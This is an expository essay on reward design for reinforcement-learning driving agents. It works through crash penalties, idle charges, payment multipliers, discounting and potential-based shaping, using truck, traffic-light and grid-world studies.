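A reward that prices crashes correctly can still encourage reckless driving if it charges too much for staying parked. With the idle charge in place and a crash priced at the mixed average, the reward would favour driving even for a truck that crashed more often than a sober 16-year-old. Without the idle charge, the same crash price would favour driving only for a truck that crashed less often than drivers in their fifties. A designer who kept the idle charge and wanted at most one crash per million kilometres would have to price a crash at about 3.4 million euros, 13 times the mixed average.

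Profit has a similar effect. If the markup were a more typical 1% instead of 20%, a clean trip would earn about 2.3 cents. Even with a crash price of only 1,000 euros, parking would then be better for any truck that crashed more than once in about 95,000 kilometres. Under SUMO's own driving model, trips cost more than the payment. At that cost, a truck with free parking should never leave.

Pathare and colleagues trained the best agent in the study with the payment for arrival multiplied by 36, and it crashed or left the road on 0.8% of test trips. At the original prices, its trips would lose about 8.80 euros on average, which is worse than standing still for 500 seconds. Driving and standing still would tie at a failure rate of 0.74%. That is close enough to 0.8% that the difference could be luck, but a reward should score a good driver well above a parked truck.

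The comparison with people is also inexact because the human figures cover all roads and mostly cars, and leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police. The truck drives only on a highway, and its 1,000-euro charge also applies to near-collisions.

### Would a realistic penalty stop the agent from driving?

The usual defence of small crash penalties is that large ones prevent learning. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, it correctly learns not to drive. It then stays still and never gets the practice that would make it safe.

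At the truck's prices, even a small crash penalty can make an idle run score higher than driving early in training. If a beginner crashes on half of its trips, driving scores higher only if a crash costs less than about 13 euros. At a crash rate of 5%, that limit rises to nearly 150 euros, and it reaches 1,000 euros only when the crash rate falls to 0.74%.

Knox and colleagues accept that this is a difficulty but reject the conclusion. How much an agent can learn from a given penalty depends on how well it already drives, but the definition of good driving shouldn't change with the agent's skill. They suggest giving the agent a good enough starting policy, or starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The low penalty is then a temporary shaping reward, and by the end of training the agent is working towards the real objective. This seems right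 in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and listed a demonstration as future work.

Raising the crash penalty also has a practical limit. One crash per million kilometres is about one crash in 455,000 of these truck trips. Training for a million steps, as in the truck study, covers around 8,000 trips at the pace of the better agents. An agent that already drove that safely would probably never crash during training, so it could learn nothing more from the penalty.

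In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a car learned safe policies even when the crash penalty was zero. It received a shaping reward at each step for driving that looked safe, and a crash stopped any further reward, so the car lost whatever it would have earned on the rest of the drive. The indifference test accounts for such losses because it compares whole trips. The lost reward makes crashing worse than driving on safely, but it does not establish that the car would stay parked if it could not drive safely.

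A designer also has to check which reward values the algorithm actually learns from. Some training software clips rewards to a fixed range. In Knox's example, a designer sets a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty is only as large as the arrival reward. Discounting can also shrink a collision penalty. One of the driving papers used a discount factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a penalty five seconds ahead counted for about half a percent of its value. Knox recommends calculating how far ahead rewards still have a meaningful effect on the algorithm.

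### Driving rewards since the survey

Later reviews found some of the same problems. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out that a fixed crash penalty is the same for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. They also note that a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle may score higher by driving into it than by waiting, and they call for a standard way to validate rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts the reward terms that researchers use in CARLA, a popular driving simulator. Many of these are still shaping terms, such as penalties for jittery steering.

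These reviews are not a repeat of the original audit, but the same arithmetic works on any published formula. Several rewards from 2025 and 2026 do badly on it:

- In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal earns 1 point, a collision costs 0.75 and the car can carry on afterwards. A car that hits something and then arrives has 0.25 points, more than a parked car. Even if the crash ended the trip, the break-even risk would be 57%.
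- *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those terms alone, driving beats parking up to a 62.5% chance of hitting a pedestrian.
- *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) varies the collision penalty at random during training. At the strictest setting, a crash at 10 metres per second costs 4 points and reaching a goal earns 1, so the break-even risk on a drive with one goal is 20%.
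- Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give 0.25 points per waypoint. At their strictest setting, a crash at 10 metres per second costs 2 points, so a car that crashes after its ninth waypoint is ahead of one that never set off.

Not all of these are mistakes. Sisask et al. vary the penalties on purpose to get both careless and careful drivers in the simulated traffic, and the agent receives the penalty settings as an input. The second reward in the list belongs to a method for controlling the risk of rare events, so its trained car may be far more careful than the reward alone suggests. In simulation, where a crash harms nobody, it can be enough that arriving scores higher than crashing, but none of these formulas would be a safe basis for deciding whether a real car should set off.

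### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

Most researchers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the weights and try again, without first testing the reward on paper. All eight teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and found that 22 had worked this way and only two had scored example trips.

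Trial and error catches blatant loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found none. But a reward tuned with one algorithm may suit only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible fed, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

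In one study, researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. With one reward, agents were fed for about 232,000 steps over all of training under one standard algorithm and 107 under another.

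Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students. Of the 22 whose results allowed the comparison, 15 chose a reward that did much worse with at least one standard algorithm than another reward they had already tried. Of all 30, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong when the food and water were far apart. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good and gave it 0.3 points per step, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

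That participant had ranked the situations sensibly but hadn't added up the points over time. Most participants made the same mistake, with 83% judging each situation by how good it seemed at that moment. A driving reward that adds points for speed at every step but subtracts points only once for a crash has the same problem, which becomes clear when you calculate the total for a whole trip.

Booth and colleagues advise designers to write two versions of the reward. The first defines the task and stays fixed. The second helps a particular algorithm learn, and designers can tune it freely because they still use the first to measure the result. Knox and colleagues would change the first version only if watching an agent shows the designer that it defined the task wrongly.

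A designer can check the fixed version against more than one pair of trips with a score proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025). A person ranks several trips, or random draws between trips, and the designer ranks the same ones by their average return under the reward. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. In a study where 11 practitioners chose between rewards for the food-and-water task, they picked a reward that trained well 41% more often when they had the score.

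The score treats all disagreements as equally serious, which is a weakness for driving. Knox's reward gives 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of crashing has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, for a score of 0.67. That is fairly high, even though the reward favours driving over parking up to a crash risk of one in six.

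A test on paper also depends on which trips the designer thinks of. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes software that searches for traffic scenes that reveal flaws in a reward. These scenes helped a simulated designer more than random scenes or scenes that looked difficult. One useful scene was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led the self-driving car to crash. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers will miss such cases. Its agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and acts cautiously in unfamiliar ones.

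Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes several rewards as code, software trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. The study covers simulated robots rather than vehicles. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. A robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task matched the benchmark scores fairly closely for simple arm movements but only weakly for patient care, where a video doesn't show how hard the robot is pressing.

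## Why agents can fail to learn from realistic costs

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still be very hard to learn from. The euro-based truck reward ranks a safe delivery above standing still, and standing still above a crash, but an agent trained on it almost never delivered its load.

### The truck experiments

Pathare and colleagues first trained the agent with PPO on the plain euro prices, plus the small lane-change penalty. In tests, it reached the target on 3.6% of trips and ran out of time on 93.4%. It averaged 2.39 metres per second, about the speed of a slow jog. Electricity cost only 0.26 euros per trip, but the driver's time cost 6.62 euros.

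The researchers then multiplied the payment for arriving. At 10 times the real payment, the truck drove even more slowly and arrived on 1% of trips. At 36 times the real payment, or about 100 euros per delivery, it arrived on 98.8% of trips and averaged 18.24 metres per second. Energy and the driver together cost 3.58 euros per trip, less than the 3.85 euros under SUMO's own driving model.

The version of the study published in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2026 replaces that test with another. Pathare and colleagues cut the penalty for each hazard from 1,000 euros to 100 and multiplied the payment by 1, 5, 10 and 20. The truck arrived on 2.2%, 13.6%, 68.2% and 99.2% of trips, respectively.

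Together, the two tests suggest the payment and the penalty both mattered. With the payment at 10 times its real value, the truck arrived on 1% of trips under the full penalty and 68.2% under the reduced one. With the payment at its real value, reducing the penalty made no useful difference. This comparison assumes nothing else changed between the two versions of the study.

In another set of runs, Pathare and colleagues removed the weights and the lane-change penalty, trained for 1.7 million steps, and encouraged the agent to try more varied actions. The truck still arrived on only 2.5% of trips, averaged over five trained agents.

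The researchers also tried a curriculum, which introduces a difficult task in stages. In the first stage, the agent paid only for hazards and the driver's time, and it arrived on 44.8% of trips. The second stage added the cost of electricity. Average speed fell from 11.38 to 3.80 metres per second, and arrivals fell to 10.35%. The third stage added the payment for arriving, but arrivals fell again, to 7.15%.

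Dividing the driver and electricity charges at each step by the distance the truck covered in that step did raise arrivals, to 73.25% without the curriculum and 73.5% with it. The curriculum therefore added almost nothing.

### Scoring every agent at the same prices

These results leave open whether crawling was a mistake. If the plain prices favour crawling, the agent did what the reward paid for, and the designer should change the prices. If they don't, the agent failed to learn. One way to find out is to score every agent at the true prices: 2.78 euros for each arrival, minus the cost of energy and the driver, minus 1,000 euros for each crash or road exit. For the first crawling agent, the average per trip is

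0.036 × 2.78 − 6.88 − 0.03 × 1,000 ≈ −37 euros

The last column of the table shows the same calculation for all the agents. Pathare and colleagues published the other figures but not these scores.

| Reward used in training | Arrived | Crashed or left the road | Speed, m/s | Energy and driver, euros | Score at true prices, euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (truck stands still) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 6.94 | −7 |
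| Plain prices | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.39 | 6.88 | −37 |
| Payment × 10 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.56 | 6.91 | −29 |
| Payment × 36 | 98.8% | 0.8% | 18.24 | 3.58 | −9 |
| Penalties ÷ 10 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.75 | 6.87 | −33 |
| Penalties ÷ 10, payment × 5 | 13.6% | 2.8% | 2.78 | 6.60 | −34 |
| Penalties ÷ 10, payment × 10 | 68.2% | 2.2% | 11.16 | 4.78 | −25 |
| Penalties ÷ 10, payment × 20 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 18.36 | 3.74 | −9 |
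| Plain prices, longer training | 2.5% | 6.2% | 2.14 | 6.64 | −69 |
| Plain prices, curriculum | 7.15% | 9.6% | 2.99 | 6.37 | −102 |
| Costs divided by distance | 73.25% | 3.5% | 14.42 | 4.50 | −37 |
| Costs divided by distance, curriculum | 73.5% | 2.9% | 14.18 | 4.60 | −32 |

The first crawling agent's poor result was mainly a failure of learning. Measured by the prices it trained on, it did far worse than a truck that never moved. It also did far worse than the agent with the inflated payment, even though that agent had trained on the wrong prices.

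The journal version suggests that large penalties can lead an agent to concentrate on avoiding hazards, for example by driving very slowly, and to neglect the target. This may explain why the agent drove so slowly, but it still crashed or left the road about once every 29 kilometres, compared with once every 273 kilometres for the agent with 36 times the payment.

The agent trained on the speed-based proxy also scored better in euros than those trained on the plain prices. With its 1.6% rate of crashes and road exits, it would score about −17 euros if its running costs were close to those of the best euro-trained agents.

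Crashes dominate all of these scores, and the crash rates are based on few crashes. The percentages in the first two tests are consistent with samples of 500 trips, the number Pathare and colleagues used in an earlier experiment. If the samples were that size, 0.8% is four crashes and 3% is fifteen. Allowing for chance, the agent with 36 times the payment could score anywhere from about −3 to −21, and the crawler from −24 to −56, so the gap between them is probably real.

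Pathare and colleagues did not report the number of near-collisions, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The reward subtracts 1,000 euros for each one, so if the faster agent had a near-collision on an extra 3 trips in 100, it would score no better than the slower one. The score for standing still is also uncertain, because it holds only if no car hits, or nearly hits, a truck stopped in a highway lane.

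### What made the plain prices hard to learn from

In theory, a perfect trip earns 0.46 euros and a crash costs 1,000. PPO trains a second network to predict future rewards by reducing the square of its errors, so an error of 1,000 euros counts nearly five million times as much as one of 0.46 euros. While the agent still crashes often, errors in predicting crashes outweigh the small differences in reward between a good trip and a slow one.

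Those small differences also favour the wrong behaviour in the short run. At 22 metres per second, electricity adds about 0.9 cents per second to the cost of the driver, so slowing down improves the reward immediately. Going faster saves wages only by ending the trip sooner, and an agent that never arrives doesn't experience that saving. This fits the curriculum results, where the truck slowed sharply as soon as electricity costs were added to the reward.

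Dividing the costs by distance makes the benefit of speed immediate, but it also changes what the agent is rewarded for. The driver charge for one second falls from 0.7 cents at 2 metres per second to 0.06 cents at 22, so the agent gains from speeding up even if it never arrives.

Discounting shrinks the distant benefit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 2.78-euro payment is worth 1.02 euros when it is 100 steps away. The costs of an ideal trip come to 1.47 euros after discounting, for a total of −0.45 euros. Standing still for 500 steps comes to −1.38 euros. Driving is still better, but its advantage shrinks from 7.40 euros to 0.93. A crash halfway through the trip still costs about 600 euros, so the break-even crash risk drops from 0.74% per trip to about 0.15%, and all the trained agents crashed more often than that.

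Real trips were also slower and more expensive than the ideal one. The agent with 36 times the true payment took 126 steps on average and spent 3.58 euros, so at the true payment it would have lost 0.80 euros even when it arrived safely. If energy use was spread evenly over the trip, the trip was worth about −1.25 euros after discounting, only 13 cents more than standing still, so the discounted reward gave the agent almost no incentive to arrive.

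Discounting doesn't explain the crashes, however. Judging by the average trip length, the crawler crashed early enough for the crashes to cost at least 3 euros a trip even after discounting, more than twice the cost of standing still. The agent had little to gain from learning to deliver, but it also failed to learn to stop, which would have saved it a lot.

The agent may also have lacked information it needed. The study's list of observations includes the truck's speed and lane but not its position along the road or the time remaining. Without these, the agent can't distinguish between being 50 metres from its payment and having just set off. The 2026 follow-up, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, added position to the list but also changed the training method, so its better results do not show how much the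 missing position mattered.

The speed-based reward avoids most of these problems because it gives the agent a reward at every step and only a small penalty for a crash. *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic* (Pathare, 2026), a thesis covering both truck studies, likewise concludes that the cost-based reward was harder to train on and less stable than the simpler one.

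### A traffic light rewarded for low emissions

Something similar happened in a study where the goal was lower carbon dioxide emissions rather than profit. In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) trained agents to control the lights at one simulated junction. Every five seconds, the agent gives a green light to either the north–south or the east–west traffic, based on the cars' positions and speeds. The simulator, SUMO, estimates their carbon dioxide emissions.

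One agent was rewarded only for lower emissions. Others were rewarded for higher average speed, shorter queues, less braking, or a combination of two of these. All the agents used DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each available action.

The agent rewarded for low emissions improved only during its first simulated hour and ended up with higher emissions than the agent rewarded for speed. The agent rewarded for both short queues and little braking had the lowest emissions. The queue reward alone reduced emissions somewhat. The braking reward alone did not reduce them at all, probably because an agent can avoid braking by keeping cars stopped at a red light with their engines running.

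The weighting of the measures also mattered. Schumacher and colleagues tried nine weightings of queues and braking, with six agents for each. Equal weights gave the lowest emissions, both in steady traffic and in traffic that temporarily exceeded the junction's capacity. When one measure had nearly all the weight, the agents did about as badly as with that measure alone. Combining queues with speed worked only when the weight on queues was zero or close to it.

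Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the emissions reward was too easy, so that the agent settled on a poor policy after seeing very little data. The training settings suggest another explanation. DQN uses an older copy of its own network to estimate what will follow the next action. The researchers updated that copy every 10,000 steps, so it changed only twice in a run of about 21,800 steps. Each update lets the agent look roughly one decision further ahead, so by the end it was probably looking about three decisions, or 15 seconds, ahead.

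Over 15 seconds, a green light can raise emissions, because cars pulling away burn more fuel than cars standing still. The benefit comes later, when fewer cars are waiting. Average speed rises as soon as the cars move. This would explain why the speed reward worked better, but it fits the queue reward's failure less well, because a green light shortens a queue within seconds. With longer training, the emissions reward might do much better. The truck agents trained for around 50 times as many steps, so short training is a less likely explanation for their failure.

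### Informative and expressive rewards

Schumacher and colleagues used their results to define two properties of a reward. A reward is informative if an agent trained on it gets close to the best score that any agent has achieved on it. If R is the trained agent's score, R* is the best known score and δ is a tolerance chosen by the designer, the condition is

|R − R*| < δ

A reward is expressive if higher scores go with better results on the real goal. Schumacher and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Since the goal was to reduce emissions, they required a correlation of −0.3 or lower between an agent's scores and its emissions during training.

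| Reward | Correlation with emissions | Expressive? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | −1.00 | Yes | No |
| Speed | −0.83 | Yes | Yes |
| Short queues | −0.36 | Yes | No |
| Little braking | 0.51 | No | Yes |
| Queues and braking | −0.89 | Yes | Yes |
| Queues and speed | Not given | Yes | No |

The emissions reward is perfectly expressive because it measures the goal itself, but the agent learned little from it. The agent did learn to score well on the braking reward, but its emissions tended to rise as its score improved. The truck's plain prices have the same problem as the emissions reward. The agent trained on them scored −37 euros, while an agent trained on a different reward scored −9 euros when measured by the same prices.

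Passing both tests is limited evidence that a reward serves the goal. The best known score comes from the agents trained so far, so if they are all poor, a poor reward can pass. The correlation covers only the behaviour an agent tried during training, and a better agent might find ways to raise its reward without helping the goal. Schumacher and colleagues couldn't predict which combinations of rewards would work from how each reward did alone. They studied a single simulated junction and proposed testing the results with real traffic data.

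### When the agent should have a different goal from its designer

Well before these experiments, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto, Jonathan Sorg and others had asked whether an agent's reward should match its designer's goal at all. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) started from animals, with evolution as the designer. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, developed the idea into a general framework that judges a reward by how well the animals or agents pursuing it do across a range of environments.

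Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the question to artificial agents. The designer has a way of scoring everything the agent does over its lifetime. The agent pursues its own reward, which the designer may choose freely. The optimal reward problem is to find

R* = the reward R that maximises E[F(h) | the agent pursues R]

Here h is the history of what the agent sees and does, F is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average over the histories that might occur. The designer's own goal is one of the candidates for R, so the best reward cannot do worse than that goal. Sorg and colleagues argued that another reward often does better when the agent has some limit, such as poor foresight, missing information or a crude model of the world.

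The first experiment used a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm appears at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. A bird that can plan eight moves ahead can always find a route to the worm. A bird that plans fewer moves ahead often finds no reward within its planning range, so it wanders at random.

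Sorg and colleagues gave the bird an extra reward for actions it had not recently taken in its current position, and searched for the best balance between this reward and the one for eating. The extra reward made the bird explore systematically. It helped most when the bird could plan a moderate distance ahead, and in some cases it helped as much as planning two moves further. It did not help a bird that couldn't plan at all, or one that could already plan eight moves ahead.

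In the second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit but couldn't see the worm until it reached it. When its only reward was for eating, the designer's exact goal, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps. Like the crawling truck, it did much worse than an agent that had learned nothing, since a bird that moved at random ate one every 167 steps. The best reward Sorg and colleagues found put almost seven times as much weight on trying neglected actions as on eating. With that reward, the bird ate one worm every 13 steps, compared with one every 9 for a bird that could remember where it had already looked.

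Another experiment used Acrobot, a standard test problem in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer wants the tip to get there in as few steps as possible. Adding a reward for the height of the tip sped up learning at every level of detail in the agent's estimates except the coarsest. Height plays much the same role as speed does for the truck.

In this theory's terms, the designer's goal in the truck study is profit at the true prices, and the inflated payment is a better reward for a limited agent. If the fast agent always arrived and never crashed, it would score −0.80 euros a trip. Inflating the payment raised the score from −37 to −9 euros, about three quarters of the way to −0.80.

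A designer could improve the agent instead of changing the reward, and sometimes that works better. Pathare and colleagues kept the speed-based reward but let conventional software control the acceleration, rather than having the agent choose each change of speed. Arrivals rose from 70.6% to 97.8%, and crashes and road exits fell from 29.4% to 1.6%. In Acrobot, however, Sorg and colleagues found that changing the reward often helped more than further adjusting the level of detail in the agent's estimates.

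Finding a good reward can also take a lot of computation, because the designer has to train or simulate an agent for every candidate. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey of how agents explore, describes later work in which Sorg and colleagues improve the reward gradually instead of searching through many fixed ones.

Extra rewards can also do harm. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) analyse how rewards meant to guide exploration affect agents that learn imperfectly. The most useful reward may change as the agent learns. In an example from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the designer penalises only the worst action at first, waits for the agent to stop taking it, and then penalises the next worst as well.

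Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. If so, the best multiplier for the truck's payment should move towards 1 as the agent improves, so a designer who upgrades the agent should retest the multiplier and score the results at the true prices.

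## Making a realistic objective learnable

Rewarding the truck with 36 times the real price for each delivery made it arrive on almost every trip, which the real price had failed to do. Designers have several other ways to make a realistic reward easier to learn from. Some keep the original goal, while others replace it in ways that are easy to miss. Replacing the goal can still be worthwhile, as the truck's scores in euros showed, but the designer needs to know how much the new goal differs from the original.

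### Multiplying the payment

Multiplying every term of a reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. Pathare and colleagues multiplied only the payment, which makes a crash cheaper relative to a delivery. They did not work out by how much, but the indifference test gives the answer. At 36 times the real price the payment is 100.08 euros, so a clean trip that costs 2.315 euros earns 97.77. Standing still costs 6.94 euros and a crash halfway costs 1,001.16, as before. The break-even crash risk is therefore

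q = (97.77 + 6.94) / (97.77 + 1,001.16) ≈ 9.5%

At the real payment it was 0.74%. The table gives the same calculation for the other weightings in the two versions of the study.

| Payment | Charge for a hazard, euros | Break-even crash risk per trip | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real price | 1,000 | 0.74% | 300 km |
| × 10 | 1,000 | 3.2% | 69 km |
| × 36 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 22 km |
| Real price | 100 | 7.3% | 29 km |
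| × 5 | 100 | 16% | 12 km |
| × 10 | 100 | 26% | 7 km |
| × 20 | 100 | 39% | 5 km |

The agents that delivered reliably were far from these limits. Both the agent with 36 times the payment and the one with 20 times the payment and reduced penalties crashed or left the road on 0.8% of trips. A crash also forfeits the inflated payment, so a truck that can drive safely has a strong incentive to do so. The limits matter when the truck can't drive safely. If a damaged sensor raised the crash risk to 5%, then at the real prices the truck would lose an average of about 50 euros by setting off and 7 by standing still, so it should not move. With 36 times the payment, it would earn an average of about 43 euros by setting off.

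The larger payment also increases the penalty for delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, the payment loses 1% of its value for each second of delay. At the real price, the loss is 2.8 cents a second, about twice the driver's wage. At 36 times the price, it is 1 euro a second, or 72 times the wage, and the cost of electricity hardly matters. The 25-metre-per-second speed cap and the surrounding traffic kept this effect from showing in the results.

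A designer could limit the damage by phasing out the additional 97.30 euros per delivery before training ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues that similarly shrinks an added reward to nothing during training, so that the agent finishes on the original goal. This might not work for the truck. It slowed sharply in the curriculum experiment once it was charged for electricity, and it could go back to crawling as the bonus disappeared.

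### Dividing the costs by distance

The other change Pathare and colleagues tried was to divide the driver and electricity charges by distance, which converts them from euros per second to euros per metre. This changes more than the units, because the agent still adds up the charges every second, so a faster trip adds up fewer of them.

At a constant speed v, a trip of length L takes L/v one-second steps. In the symbols of the cheapest-speed formula, where w is the driver's cost per second and p the price of energy, the total charge for the trip is

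K = (L/v) × [w/v + p(½ρCAv² + R)]

The part in square brackets is the real cost per metre, so K is the real cost of the trip divided by the speed. A truck that drives faster pays less under this formula even when the trip really costs the same. Setting the derivative to zero gives

½ρCAv³ − Rv − 2w/p = 0

With the study's numbers, this becomes 2.205v³ − 1,962v − 200,000 = 0, which gives a best speed of about 51 metres per second, or 185 kilometres per hour. The speed that actually minimises the cost is about 28 metres per second. Neither figure appears in the study, and its results could not have revealed the difference, because the simulator caps the truck at 25 metres per second and both formulas make that the best speed on an open road.

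The change would alter the speed of some trucks despite the cap. For the heavier, less streamlined truck in the 2026 follow-up, with no driver and a vehicle charge of 20 euros an hour, the cheapest speed is 17.7 metres per second. Dividing the costs by distance raises the calculated best speed to about 36 metres per second, so the agent would drive at the cap and spend about 8% more per trip than necessary. The calculated speed also becomes dependent on rolling resistance, which makes it higher for a loaded truck than for an empty one.

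At very low speeds, however, the charge becomes very large. When a truck creeps along at 10 centimetres per second, its driver costs about 14 cents a second, or 70 euros over a 500-second run. If that is the alternative to driving, the break-even crash risk is about 7% per trip. At a standstill the formula divides by zero, so the programmer has to substitute another number, which determines how much danger is worth accepting under the reward to get the truck moving.

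So much distortion gains the designer little, since the resulting agents scored about as badly at the true prices as the first crawling agent.

### Paying the money out along the route

It is possible to reward progress at every step without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell set out the method in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer first gives every situation a number, called its potential, which says roughly how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an additional reward of

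F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves somewhere more promising and loses when it moves back.

To see why the best policies stay the same, add up the additional rewards over a whole run of T steps, with each one discounted in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so this term changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. A car that drives in circles may collect a positive reward on parts of the circle, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that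 it cannot raise its total by looping.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Most of the shaping in the driving literature is of this other kind. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, points out that even a bonus given once for reaching a milestone can change which runs the agent prefers. A bonus given at every step is worse, since it can encourage the agent to put off finishing.

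For the truck, a natural potential is the share of the route covered so far multiplied by the 2.78-euro payment. Ignoring discounting, the truck then receives an advance of 0.126 cents for each metre. At 22 metres per second, it receives 2.8 cents a second, against 2.3 cents for the driver and electricity. Good driving now makes a small profit every second, while standing still loses 1.4 cents. At low speeds, going one metre per second faster also immediately brings in another 0.126 cents a second, and adds only about 0.03 cents a second in electricity to maintain the higher speed.

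On arrival, the truck repays the 2.78 euros it has received in advances and collects the real payment, so the two cancel. If it crashes halfway, it must repay 1.39 euros on top of the 1,000-euro charge. It must also repay its advances if time runs out. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits Grześ (2017) with the rule that, in tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final situation. If the programmer forgets this, a truck that stops a metre short of its target keeps nearly the whole payment.

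Discounting removes most of this encouragement, although the theorem still holds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula every second subtracts 1% of the advance so far. After about a sixth of the route, this deduction cancels out the half-cent profit, and each remaining step shows a loss.

The method also does not repair a goal that was wrong to begin with. It preserves the agent's discounted goal, under which a typical real trip was worth only 13 cents more than standing still. The designer would have to change the discount factor first. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an ideal trip's advantage over standing still from 0.93 euros to about 5.80 euros.

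The guarantee covers only what the best policy is, not how quickly an agent finds it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can greatly change how much the shaping helps. If the designer of the truck reward sets the potential to −2.78 euros at the start and zero at the target, the advance per metre stays the same. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a truck standing at the starting line now receives 2.8 cents a second, twice its driver's wage, so an agent early in training would learn that staying parked is profitable.

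The size of the potential also matters in practice. A designer might want to pay out 100 euros along the route, to match the payment that worked. Under the theorem, delivering would still be the best policy, but the truck would lose the 100 euros on arrival and receive 2.78. An agent that was still learning might well learn to avoid the finish.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, an agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly as it would if its initial estimates of future reward included the potential. Potential-based shaping therefore fits Sutton and Barto's advice on where to put a designer's knowledge. The proof does not automatically extend to agents that use neural networks, such as the truck agent.

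Pathare and colleagues did not try potential-based shaping, so nobody knows whether it would get the truck to its destination. Trying it would take very little effort, but the agent should be able to observe its position on the road, since it can't otherwise predict how much of the shaping reward it will later lose.

### Keeping the objectives apart

The truck's energy, time and safety goals conflict, and a single reward fixes the trade-off between them. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* instead gives the agent three separate rewards at each step, all in euros. The safety reward is the payment for arriving, now 4.41 euros, minus 1,000 euros for a collision. The other two are the driver and electricity costs.

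The user chooses three weights that add to 1, and the policy network receives them as input along with information about the traffic. For each of the truck's eight actions, the network calculates one score per objective, and the weights combine the three scores into one. The same network can then drive economically or quickly without retraining.

Training has to cover many different weightings. After each round of 10,000 steps, the software estimates which weighting leaves the current policies furthest short of what is achievable, and trains on that one next. It splits training about equally between the new weighting and a pool that includes earlier ones, so that the network retains what it has learned. The main experiments ran for 100 rounds, or a million steps.

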